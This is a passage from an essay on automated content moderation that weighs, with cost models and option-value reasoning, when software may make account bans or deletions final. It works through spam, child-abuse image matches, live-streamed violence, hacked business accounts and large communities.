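Slow, careless review makes final bans look better, so a company that wants to drop review has an incentive to do it badly. If a hold lasts so long that it costs an innocent user €1,200, and reviewers catch only half the mistakes, then *rL* − *H* is negative and the final ban is cheaper at any error rate. A company that gets this result should shorten the hold and improve the review.

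The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Violators whom reviewers wrongly clear.** If reviewers clear 2% of violators, and each does €100 of harm before the platform catches them again, the effective cost of a review rises from €2 to about €4. The limit for the established user doubles to about 0.2%. For people who make credible threats, the harm could be far larger.
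- **Rights.** Someone accused of child abuse may be owed a hearing whatever it costs. Counting losses in money also gives a rich shopkeeper's account more protection than a poor teenager's.
- **Correlated errors.** An average error rate of 0.05% could mean a steady trickle of mistakes, or a single bug that bans thousands of people in a day.
- **Attackers.** The model treats *e* as fixed, but final bans are worth more to someone who wants a rival gone, so making bans final would probably push *e* up.

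All but the first of these count against final bans.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open. Suppose someone could develop a piece of wild land now but will know more about its value in a few years. Because development can't be undone, waiting lets them use that knowledge when they decide, a benefit left out of a simple comparison of today's expected gains. Economists call this benefit option value.

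Suppose a flagged user has €2,000 to lose and a 3% chance of being innocent. Deleting the account today costs €60 on average. Suppose also that a hold would cost an innocent user €20, a review costs €2, and evidence that settles the case will arrive during the hold. Waiting then costs €2.60 on average, so being able to wait is worth €57.40, though it would be worth nothing if no new evidence could arrive.

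In the cost model, reviewers catch a fixed share of mistakes, but in reality that share can grow with time. Mark, for example, didn't receive the police report that cleared him until ten months after the ban.

The DSA's preamble similarly suggests that when the largest platforms assess the risks their services create for society, they consider whether the harm could be irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

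The comparison with land has limits, because a shop on hold may go bankrupt while the platform keeps its options open, whereas the valley loses nothing while its owner waits. New knowledge about a valley may also turn up by itself, but evidence about a ban usually comes from the user. A platform that freezes accounts and ignores appeals therefore keeps the option to reverse its decision but never uses it. Waiting can also close off somebody else's choices. If a platform leaves a stolen intimate image online while it gathers evidence, it can't undo the views the image gets in the meantime.

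Someone may also misuse the option to lift a ban. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he reinstated more than 6,000 previously banned users, according to Blackwell. The share of hate speech on the site quadrupled in the weeks after the takeover, though Musk had also cut half the staff, so the reinstatements may not be the main cause. Anyone who had relied on those bans for their safety had good reason to want them final. But deleting the accounts would have protected them only to a limited extent, since an owner who wants banned users back can let them open new accounts.

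### Five cases

Taken strictly, the four views lead to different answers about whether a machine may make a ban or deletion final.

| Case | Never | Only when little is at stake | Whenever the machine is more accurate | Whenever the system passes an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam account | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account that shared a known child-abuse image | No | No | Yes, if the machine is also better at telling who shared it | Yes, if the audit covers hijacked accounts |
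| Account that streamed apparent violence | No | No | Not for rare or ambiguous cases | Only with enough cases to test |
| Hacked business account | No | No | Not if reviewers have evidence that the machine lacks | Not without proof of a very low error rate |
| Large community | No | No | Only if it also judges the effect on members better | Only if the limit reflects the number of members |

Closing accounts for bulk spam is the best candidate for a sanction that a machine could make final. Suppose a platform closes 10,000 accounts for spam and 100 of them belong to real people, who lose €5 each. Reviewing every case first would cost €20,000 and prevent at most €500 of losses.

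Reviewing only the appeals can be worth the cost, even though prior review isn't. If half of the real people appeal and so do ten spammers, the 60 reviews cost €120 and save up to €250. But if the spammers automate 1,000 appeals, the reviews cost €2,100, which is more than they could save.

The platform can keep out most of those fake appeals with a test that takes it almost no effort to run. Pickles (2020), testifying to the US House of Representatives for Twitter, said the company had challenged more than 97 million suspicious accounts in the first half of 2019. The challenges included picking out parts of an image, typing words from the screen and resetting a password. A challenge puts the account on hold, and an honest user can lift the hold in a minute without waiting for staff. If nobody responds for a few months, the platform can close the account with little risk. Some spammers will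 pay people to solve the puzzles. Some honest users can't see the image or no longer have the email address, so they need another way to get back in. An account with years of real conversations doesn't count as a throwaway account, even if it has started to send spam.

**Matches to known child-abuse images** are harder because software can identify the image with near certainty and still penalize an innocent person. If people have checked the picture and the upload is an exact copy, software can block it for good without another review, since even an innocent user has no claim to get it back. If the list of known images contains a mistake, the platform has to correct it and lift every penalty that resulted.

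Whether to ban the account is a separate question. Suppose the match is always right but one in 200 accounts that share such an image has been hijacked, so *e* is 0.5%. Let a wrongful ban with a police report cost the owner €20,000, a hold €100 and a specialist's review €10, and let reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes. A final ban would be cheaper than review only if *e* were below about 0.08%. The reviewer needs the login records and the messages around the upload, but doesn't need to see the image again, which spares them the worst part of the job.

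The report to the police often can't wait for that review. Under the DSA's preamble, platforms should inform the authorities without delay if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and explain the suspicion. The platform could tell investigators that software made the match, that nobody has yet checked who was using the account, and whether there are signs that it was hijacked.

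Speed matters most for **live-streamed violence**, where even a temporary hold does some irreversible damage. If software cuts off a witness filming a police shooting, the people who needed to see it at that moment miss it. The same software has to cut off a killer broadcasting a murder, and it may have only seconds to tell the two apart.

The platform should accept that loss when the evidence of an attack is strong, because viewers can't unsee a murder and the killer may want the audience. But it can keep recording after cutting the broadcast. A reviewer who finds that the stream came from a witness can then publish the whole recording, and prosecutors can use it if it shows a crime. Streams that look like a killing are presumably rare enough for a large platform to have someone check each one within minutes. Once that person has confirmed an attack, software can remove exact copies without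 further review, though a news report that includes a short excerpt needs separate review.

A hacked business account is a bad candidate for a final ban because the owner is innocent even though the content breaks the rules. A temporary hold may even help the owner by stopping the hijacker from cheating customers in the business's name. Twitter forced password resets to protect accounts that might have been compromised. A reset works only if the message goes to an address the hijacker hasn't changed.

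If a wrongful ban costs the business €20,000, a hold €500 and a careful review €30, and reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, a final ban is cheaper only if the error rate *e* is below about 0.26%. Meta is unlikely to meet that limit. In the first half of 2025, it restored about 26 Instagram accounts in the EU for every 100 it terminated for fraud and deception. Even if only one in 50 of those restorations corrected a real mistake, the error rate would be about 0.5%, twice the limit. An owner who recovers a hacked account also needs a way to appeal, even if Meta was right to close it.

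**Deleting a community** harms every member. If a group has a million members and each would lose only ten cents' worth of contacts and old posts, a wrongful deletion costs them €100,000 in total. Even having three people spend a whole day on a review costs very little in comparison. Freezing the group during the review would also do members some harm, so the platform should review the case quickly.

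If the owner of a million-member group has broken the rules, or some members are using it to find victims, the platform can often act on only part of the space. According to Fox News' *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case*, Roblox has a system that detects repeated abuse in one running copy of a game and shuts down that server in real time, while the game stays open. Players who did nothing wrong lose their session but can join another server. A Facebook group has no such copies, but Meta could close a single discussion or stop new posts. If the whole group exists to trade stolen images, the software can lock everyone out at once. It can treat an empty group that a bot created an hour ago as spam.
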